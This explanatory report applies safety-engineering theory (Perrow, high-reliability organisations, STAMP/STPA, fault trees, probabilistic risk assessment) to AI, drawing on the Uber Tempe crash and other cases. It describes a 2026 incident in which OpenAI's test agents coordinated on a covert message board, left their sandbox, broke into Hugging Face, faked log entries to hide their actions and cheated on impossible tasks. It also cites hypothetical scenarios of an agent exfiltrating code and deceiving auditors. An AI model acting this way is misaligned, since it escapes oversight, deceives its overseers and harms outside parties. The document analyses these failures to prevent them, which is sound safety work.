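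Dulac and colleagues criticise one definition of a high-reliability organisation, which is an organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any organisation meets it, because a dangerous plant could in theory blow up at any second. They would instead compare organisations by their accident rates for the same activity, and they note that landing on an aircraft carrier has a fairly high accident rate.

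They also object that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. On this reading, the studies support Perrow, because they show that loosely coupled systems are safe. The staff also knew nearly everything technical about their work. NASA did not have that knowledge of the space shuttle, which at any time had over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems engineers had not fully resolved. AI developers cannot read a model's behaviour from its weights, so their position is much more like NASA's.

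Even a careful organisation can get used to danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the launch decision. A few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalisation of deviance", in which people accept a departure from the rules or the design because nothing visibly bad follows, and the departure becomes the new standard.

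Williams and Yampolskiy, following earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, use this kind of slow decline to reconcile the two theories. An organisation may be highly reliable at first, but its staff then find more efficient ways to work and drift away from written procedure. This does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, which they no longer know how to do.

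Suppose a company requires two engineers to review every change that an AI agent makes to its software. The agent makes hundreds of changes a day and nearly all are fine, so the second engineer starts to approve them without reading them, and after a few months the first does too. When the software fails one night, the company needs someone who understands the changes, but neither engineer does.

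### Limits that nobody enforced

Leveson accepts much of Perrow's description but rejects his conclusion. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, rather than as a chain of broken parts. The limits are called constraints, and whatever enforces them, such as a program, driver, manager or regulator, is called a controller.

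In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) writes that a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the means to act, a way to observe the system, and an accurate model of how the system works. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The controller then takes an unsafe action, fails to take a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The hazard analysis method STPA is based on this account of control.

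Dobbe's example is the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016. The car's Autopilot feature was steering when a lorry drove across the road, and neither the car nor the driver braked. In a chain-of-events account, the causes are an inattentive driver and a camera that missed a white lorry against a bright sky. US investigators also found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was never designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The missing constraint was roughly that nobody should be able to rely on Autopilot where it cannot detect the danger. Tesla could have enforced this by checking the driver's attention or by limiting where Autopilot would switch on.

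Dulac and colleagues, one of whom is Leveson, argue that Perrow thought accidents were inevitable because the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. An enforced constraint does not depend on predicting every failure. For example, a switch that cuts the power whenever a machine's door opens will protect the operator whatever made the door open.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to make them simpler and more loosely coupled, and he thought people might eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable. They disagree about how much a system can be simplified before it stops being useful. For AI, the answer may differ between the model and its surroundings. Nobody knows how to simplify a large neural network without making it less capable, but a company can easily let the model reach fewer other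 systems.

Both theories are hard to test. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so it is hard to imagine one that would count against STAMP. Nor can an accident-free record refute a prediction that an accident will happen eventually. Shrivastava and colleagues observed that inevitability has no practical importance if the expected wait is longer than the system's life. Both theories are more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for forecasting accidents.

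### AI as a system prone to accidents

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI have both of Perrow's properties. The models are opaque, and they interact with other software faster than a person can step in. Safety features add parts that can themselves fail, and people who trust an automatic safeguard may take more risks. Competition makes these problems worse, especially in war, where Maas feared that opposing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy similarly extend Perrow's framework to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*

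Maas made an exception for slow uses. A model that advises judges on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts work slowly enough that somebody could notice. The exception covers less than it did in 2018, because many companies now let agents act without a person approving each step. Maas also doubted that there would be many warning shots, since it may be unclear what a near-accident with an AI system looks like.

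Kroll and colleagues write more about the organisation than the model. The "AUC" in their title is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two groups, and Epic's sepsis model scored poorly on it in Michigan. They accept that good scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary, but argue that these "do not on their own establish safety", because they describe a component. They compare this to Boeing's argument to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently on the 737 MAX in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and two aircraft crashed.

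Most of the causes they list are organisational habits, such as constant rushing, incentives that reward growth over caution, and managers who do not want to hear bad news. They add that a company cannot simply install a safety culture. For example, appointing an official critic who has no power over decisions creates the appearance of scrutiny but changes nothing.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a category. They think talk of AI as a disaster in itself, or of inventions that do not exist yet, distracts from how risk arises when parts interact in particular systems. They direct this criticism especially at existential risk researchers, whom they accuse of ignoring safety science.

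Yet Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had just applied STPA and other safety science methods to one of the risks that worry those researchers most. By "loss of control" they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt what AI does to a developer's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled an imaginary AI company, based on the published safety policies of real ones, that uses coding agents internally.

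Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents cover monitoring and access controls in much more detail than who is in charge. The documents mention the authority to pause or restrict a model but do not identify who holds it. They identify someone who can expand a model's use early, but nobody who can cut it back. The researchers also warn that monitoring with a 30-minute delay may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds, and that routine work can gradually weaken safeguards. They acknowledge that the companies may well have people in these roles without saying so, and that other analysts could have drawn the system differently.

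This makes the rejection of risk "from AI" look too broad. Loss of control can be analysed as an interaction between agents, monitors and managers, which is how Kroll and colleagues want people to think about risk. Their warning about scores still holds. But agents can search for ways round an inspection, which matters for safety and sets them apart from the parts in the older cases, such as a rubber seal.

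### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training several models and testing them, including on how well they could hack. It ran the hacking tests in closed environments without direct internet access, and with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many runs got their software from the same internal service, and in May agents in training began using it to leave messages for one another.

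The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August and the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or see its significance |
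| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and tightened access |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | Hacking tests resumed |
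| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the tests, linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

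The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it was an accident in the broad sense, even though the agents broke in deliberately.

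Perrow's theory explains the role of the shared service well. OpenAI had separated the runs from one another and from the internet, but both barriers depended on the one service that every run could use, which made this a common-cause failure. Training and testing were also linked, though less visibly, because the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed. Rebuilding the service wiped the board but could not remove anything the model had learned from using it, and the model's agents had a new board running by July 8.

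Perrow's other condition, tight coupling, fits this case less well. The agents were fast, but OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the worst of the break-in, and a hacking test, unlike a reactor, can be delayed. Perrow would probably class this case with the Challenger disaster, as an accident that people could have avoided.

The theory of high-reliability organisations draws attention to the warnings, which different people read at different times. One team saw the signs in May. The responders of June 27 knew that agents were passing messages. On July 5, the leaders of the response treated and repaired the outage as a security breach. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident. But better communication might not have been enough, because the staff lacked the near-complete technical knowledge that an aircraft carrier's crew has.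 According to the OpenAI technical report, such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The incident had more warning shots than Maas expected, but it supports Maas's view that people might not recognise them.

STAMP explains the most about the break-in. The constraint was that an agent under test must not act on anything outside the test, and OpenAI was poorly equipped to enforce it. Its staff could not observe enough, because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Staff also misunderstood the system, because they had not accounted for hundreds of agents working together. They could intervene, but OpenAI is only now building tools to halt tests quickly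 across the company. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A month before the break-in, Carlucci and colleagues had found that published policies lacked clear rules of this kind.

The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR reports that the test's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The test gave agents no good way to stop and report that a task could not be done, although nothing in it had malfunctioned.

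Pressure to continue may have played a part, given what Kroll and colleagues write about rush. OpenAI says that its pause and repairs after the incident caused significant costs and delays to its research. But its reports do not give the reasons for the advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7. The staff may have felt rushed, or they may have believed that they had fixed the problem. Without those reasons, it is also hard to say whether deviance had become normal. Agents had been breaking the rules for weeks without visible harm, which is how that process starts, but there is no direct evidence that staff had come to regard this as acceptable.

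OpenAI's later experiments support part of what Kroll and colleagues say. When OpenAI ran the models on the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, they tried to compromise infrastructure less often, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. How dangerous a model was depended heavily on the instructions and software around it, so no single score could have described its risk. The choice of model probably mattered as well. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although a fair comparison would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

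### What the outside investigators could check

Perrow warned that accident investigations are often far from impartial, because blaming an operator costs less than redesigning a plant. An outside investigation can help with this, and METR's provided much of the detail about what the agents did and why, but little about what the company did. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

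The evidence had gaps even for the week in question. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, which it estimates cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Most of the records were missing small pieces. About 7% contained entries that the agents had faked while experimenting with ways to hide what they did, though METR found only small and obvious cases.

The records were also far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

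OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report discloses. METR took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

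Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. METR described those instructions in general terms. But OpenAI is the only public source on what staff knew on June 27 and why they restarted the tests on July 7, and it says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings.

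## Finding hazards before deployment and estimating their risk

OpenAI and METR worked out the causes of the Hugging Face break-in after it happened. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such causes beforehand. They ask a fixed set of questions about a design, list the ways it could lead to an accident and, in many industries, estimate how likely each one is. They agree more about the value of the list than about that of the estimates.

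### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what that would do to the whole system, and what would catch the failure in time. The camera of an emergency braking system, for example, can go dark, send a blurred picture or freeze. Freezing is the most dangerous, because the software would keep receiving an image of an empty road, so engineers might add a check that successive pictures differ. FMEA is a good way to find parts that need a check or a spare, but it leaves out hazards in which nothing breaks. An FMEA of the Mars Polar Lander would include legs that jam, but probably not the misleading signals from legs that unfold as they should. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA for AI agents because it suits broken parts better than risks that come from how parts interact.

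System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to be prevented instead of the system's parts. It is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP, and looks for unsafe control in four steps. The steps are easiest to follow when applied to a real accident.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, outside a crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*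 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched back and forth between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | The classification was "other" again, and the software planned to steer round her |
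| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not infer that she was crossing the road, so for most of the approach it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found no fault in the brakes or tyres, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure, so an FMEA, which traces the effects of component failures, would have had few failures to analyse.

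### STPA's four steps

The team first agrees on the losses it will not accept, in this case somebody being killed or injured. It then lists the hazards that could lead to that loss. For automatic braking, these include a person being closer than the car's stopping distance, and the car braking hard with a lorry close behind. The team then restates each hazard as a safety constraint, for example that the car must not get closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance.

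**The control structure.** Next the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For Uber's test car it would look roughly like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | Steers, accelerates, brakes | Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) |
| Operator | The car, by overriding the software | Steers, brakes | A view of the road, and warning sounds |
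| Uber's managers | The operators and the software's settings | Train operators, set rules, correct lapses | Video from a camera facing the operator |
| State of Arizona | Uber | Can suspend testing | Very little, since it required no application for tests with an operator on board |

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A team drawing this diagram would have to decide whether to include a controller that is inactive in that mode, and would probably ask why it was off.

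**Unsafe control actions.** For every action in the diagram, the team works through the four kinds of unsafe action that STAMP distinguishes, which are the columns of this table:

| Action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software brakes hard | It does not brake hard for a person in the car's path | It brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind | It brakes too late to stop | It releases the brakes while the person is still in the way |
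| Operator takes over | The operator does nothing when the software misses a person | The operator swerves into another car | The operator takes the wheel too late | The operator hands back control before the danger has passed |
| Managers correct an inattentive operator | Nobody corrects an operator who watches a phone | Managers tell operators to watch a screen instead of the road | The correction comes weeks later | Managers stop checking operators who have a clean record |

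Three of these twelve entries describe what happened in Tempe. The software did not brake hard, the operator took the wheel too late, and nobody had corrected the operator.

The last step is to write **loss scenarios**, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In a 2024 article on its use of STPA, Google sorts these explanations into four kinds. The controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong information or none, its command may never arrive, or the thing it controls may respond wrongly.

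In the first entry in the table, the software does not brake hard for a person in the car's path. The cause may be the software itself, and anyone who checked would have found Uber's rule for emergencies. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required slowing at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held off braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

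If a person stays in the car's path, waiting a second only makes it harder for the car to stop in time. A car that could not stop within the limits before the wait could not do so afterwards either. So the software would brake hard in an emergency only if the danger changed during that second.

At 45 mph, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 42 metres to stop. Tempe police found that this car could slow at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), which would stop it in about 22 metres if the brakes acted at once. The car was therefore capable of stopping for somebody who stepped out 30 metres ahead, but Uber had programmed it not to brake that hard.

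The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when its software predicted the collision. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act and then slowed the car at 0.92 g, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

Uber's rule relied on the operator, so the team would next ask why an operator might take over too late. One reason is that the software alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, a second after the delay began. Another is that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. The NTSB cites research showing that the better the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure.

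Uber had removed one safeguard against operator distraction about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Its managers could watch video of the operators but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so a distracted operator was foreseeable. Together, the entries for the software and the operator show the flaw in the design, which left emergencies to the operator without ensuring that the operator was watching the road.

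The other kinds of explanation reveal more problems. The software lacked the information it needed because it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The Volvo's own automatic braking system could not send a command because it was switched off. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

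Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, but there were two decisions, and the NTSB gives technical reasons for both. Uber delayed its own software's braking for fear of false alarms. The Volvo's brake was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake unit could not rank competing commands. Commercial pressure may still have made these reasons easier to accept. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on the ranking, so both obstacles could have been overcome.

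Each scenario gives the team a requirement, such as "brake even if this will only soften the collision" or "detect when the operator looks away". Uber met both requirements after the crash. It also dropped the one-second delay, kept the record of a person's movements when the software reclassified them, and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and prevented the crash.

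This analysis is much easier in hindsight. A team in 2017 would have had hundreds of entries to work through and no way of knowing which three would matter. But the team could have asked the same questions before the crash, and Uber's engineers had written the braking rule themselves.

### Whether the method finds hazards in practice

Better evidence comes from teams that did not know in advance what they were looking for. Google piloted STPA on the systems that keep its online services running, and Falzone and Thomas described the pilot in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The claim about prevention is the engineers' own judgement, and the incidents involved service failures,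 not injuries.

Google gives an example of what the method looks for. One of its programs reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so the new quota it calculated was also far too low. The program delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but no notice was sent and nobody did. The change caused a significant outage when it took effect. Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but understood its input data less well. Google says it has since found hundreds of such scenarios in some of its most complex systems before they caused an outage, though it is unknown how many would have caused one. Each analysis took a few engineer-weeks, according to Google.

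The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods, though Leveson developed the method. The slides *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) list untrained team members and the lack of a review plan among the signs of a poor project. They recommend two to five days of teaching, then a first project with an experienced guide, and warn that a long spreadsheet of results is not enough. The US Air Force followed these steps in one to two weeks before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

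Researchers began applying STPA to loss of control of advanced AI in 2025. Mylius studied an imaginary AI company whose research agent might try to smuggle out the company's code, and worked out four scenarios in detail:

- Staff detect an attempt but delay the shutdown because they want to finish urgent research.
- A command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks does not wipe everything.
- The agent persuades a human auditor that malicious work is harmless.
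- The agent hides notes in ordinary files, so that its plans survive a memory wipe.

The last scenario resembles the message board that OpenAI's agents set up the following year. The first resembles the decision to let OpenAI's hacking test continue, though the reason may differ from the one Mylius gives. A method that produces such scenarios a year in advance is worth using. These resemblances are weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because Mylius chose the four scenarios as illustrations and accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too.

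*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts with the fourth step. The prompts describe what can go wrong in each part of the control loop when AI is involved, from the controller's rules and its picture of the situation to sensors and delays. They cover a simple loop in normal operation and do not fully address systems with several AI agents, so they would have been of limited help with the Hugging Face incident.

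Besides STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a related method designed for early plans. With it, they found about 50 places where the system of control described in public documents was incomplete or inconsistent. A company's own staff could take the analysis much further.

How many hazards STPA overlooks is much harder to establish, because a team usually learns of an overlooked hazard only when it causes trouble.

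### Fault trees and event trees

After listing scenarios, a team needs to decide which to deal with first. Engineers have long used fault trees and event trees for this. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe at a US nuclear plant.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failures joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, so if they are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. With an OR gate, any one failure is enough, and if the probabilities are small, the event's probability is close to their sum.

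Suppose a fleet of self-driving test cars meets 1,000 people a year who step into the road close ahead. The figures in this tree are invented, and each is a probability per encounter:

```
Nobody brakes in time: 0.0003
  AND
  ├── Software does not brake in time: 0.015
  │     OR
  │     ├── It does not recognise the person: 0.01
  │     └── It recognises the person too late: 0.005
  └── Operator does not take over in time: 0.02
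```

The OR gate gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 0.015. The AND gate gives 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.0003. If the fleet has 1,000 encounters a year, the expected number of such events is 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

An event tree starts there and traces what could happen next. Suppose the car maker's emergency brake prevents a collision nine times out of ten, and the person jumps clear in half of the remaining cases.

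| Does the car maker's brake work? | Does the person jump clear? | Outcome | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9) | Not needed | Near miss | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| No (0.1) | Yes (0.5) | Near miss | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| No (0.1) | No (0.5) | Collision | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 |

The chance of at least one collision in a year is 1 − e^(−0.015), or about 1.5%.

The trees are most useful for comparing designs. If the company switches off the car maker's brake, as Uber did, the expected number of collisions rises tenfold to 0.15 a year, and the chance of at least one rises to about 14%.

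Even when the arithmetic is correct, the tree's estimates are also only as accurate as its inputs. The tree assumes that the operator fails to take over in one encounter out of 50. Uber's operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving. If every operator did that and missed 34% of emergencies, then with the car maker's automatic braking switched off, the fleet would have about 2.5 collisions a year on average and a 92% chance of at least one.

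The AND gate calculation is also valid only if the software and the operator fail independently, but operators pay less attention to software that rarely fails. If the software failed one-tenth as often and this made operators ten times more likely to miss a failure, the number of accidents would stay the same. Darkness or glare could also make the cameras and the operator fail at the same time, which is called a common-cause failure.

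### Risk assessment adapted to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the full procedure built around such trees. In a nuclear plant, engineers identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each from how often pumps, valves and people fail, and work out where an extra safeguard would help most.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why probabilistic risk assessment does not carry over directly to AI. A neural network cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates, as an electricity grid can be divided into generators, lines and breakers. It may also fail in new ways, such as reward hacking, and a new release can suddenly change its behaviour. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

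This version changes the procedure in three ways. First, assessors search for hazards systematically rather than starting from a list of familiar dangers. They go through the AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what harm each could lead to. Second, they trace the path between the system and the harm both forwards from an ability and backwards from a disaster. Third, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

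A probability range reflects uncertainty better than a single figure such as 0.0003, but the range widens quickly when steps are combined. Suppose a path to disaster has five steps, and experts can place the probability of each only within a factor of ten. The product of the high ends is then 100,000 times the product of the low ends. Experts can still use an estimate that wide to tell that one path is far more worrying than another, but not to establish that a system is safe enough.

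Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list obstacles to better risk estimates. They focus mainly on deliberate misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but most of the obstacles also apply to accidents.

The most basic obstacle to estimating risk is the lack of failure data. Benchmark scores measure whether a model can do something, not how often it will do it in use or how much harm would follow. Incident databases are incomplete because companies report successes more readily than failures, and many entries lack details or leave unclear how much the AI contributed. There are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control, which is one reason Carlucci and colleagues gave up on quantifying that risk.

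Expert judgement can fill some gaps in the data. Nuclear safety engineers have used it for decades, usually in structured sessions with an experienced facilitator to limit the experts' biases. But experts need data to calibrate their guesses, so they are least reliable where data are missing. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of the experts, which saves time but adds no new observations of accidents.

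Models also change faster than anyone can collect data on them. For example, an estimate of cheating based on Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5 would have been more than three times too high for Opus 5.5, and the next model could just as easily cheat more.

The number of possible links between inputs is another difficulty. Five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and any pair may be related. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Analysts also disagree about what kind of diagram to use, so two teams studying the same scenario can produce results that are hard to compare.

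Finally, a fault tree includes only the scenarios somebody has thought of. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump fails, but a general-purpose AI agent can do an enormous number of things in many different settings. If OpenAI's staff had drawn up a fault tree before the Hugging Face break-in, it would probably have left out the possibility of agents working together.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

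Leveson has a more basic objection to such estimates than missing data. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that they mostly cover broken parts, because parts have failure rates, and leave out flawed requirements, software design errors and bad management decisions. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) makes the same criticism of fault trees. People can therefore be reassured by a very low estimate that leaves out the most likely causes of an accident.

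The hazard in the Tempe crash had no failure rate to estimate, because the software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second in every emergency. Once a team had noticed the delay, working out how to remove it would have been a better use of time than estimating how often it would kill someone.

But removing the delay creates another hazard. Uber introduced it because the software sometimes detected dangers that were not there, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. STPA identifies both hazards but not how cautious the braking should be. The case for estimating risk numerically is strongest here, because engineers need to know how often false alarms occur and how often they lead to a collision. Uber could measure the false alarm rate by driving, and it reported no increase when it dropped the delay and tested at up to 25 mph, though the result might be different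 at 45 mph.

Jackson and colleagues argue that without estimates of likelihood and harm, a developer cannot compare one risk with another, judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or tell whether a system's risk exceeds a regulator's limit. People will make these decisions anyway, and if they do not write down a probability, they will rely on one they have not examined. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because people have to state their assumptions to build it.

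Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different uses of risk estimates. The estimates work well for choosing between two designs when the underlying rates were measured, as with false alarms. They work badly for judging a whole AI system, because the total leaves out every scenario that is not in the tree. If a company calculates a 1.5% chance of a collision next year, that figure covers only the kinds of collision it thought of. Uber's engineers, for example, had not designed for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

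## Designing systems that stay safe when the AI component fails

Even if engineers cannot list every way an AI component might fail, they can assume that it will and design the rest of the system so that nobody gets hurt when it does. They can install backup safeguards, let a simpler program overrule the AI, give the system a safe state to fall back on, limit what the AI can reach, or have a person watch it. Engineers used all of these measures before AI existed, but most are harder to get right when the component is an AI.

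### Spare safeguards that fail together

Suppose a system has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail in one use in a billion (0.001³). But suppose 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. That cause alone produces an accident in 0.05 × 0.001 of uses, or one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the rate for independent failures.

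| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 20,000 |

When failures share a cause, the third and fourth safeguards add almost no protection. Giving each safeguard its own battery, so that only 1% of failures have a shared cause, would cut the rate to about one in 100,000.

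Giving each copy of a program its own battery does not protect against software bugs, because every copy contains the same ones. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write the program separately from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Two versions can be enough if the system has a safe state to switch to. Swedish State Railways, for example, controlled signals with two programs and turned the lights red if they disagreed.

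Multi-version programming relies on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more.

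Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

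About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to detect when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

One objection to the experiment is that its programmers were students, not professionals. Knight and Leveson replied that the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs. Supporters of N-version programming kept criticising the experiment, so the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method may be much less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests, not that it is useless.

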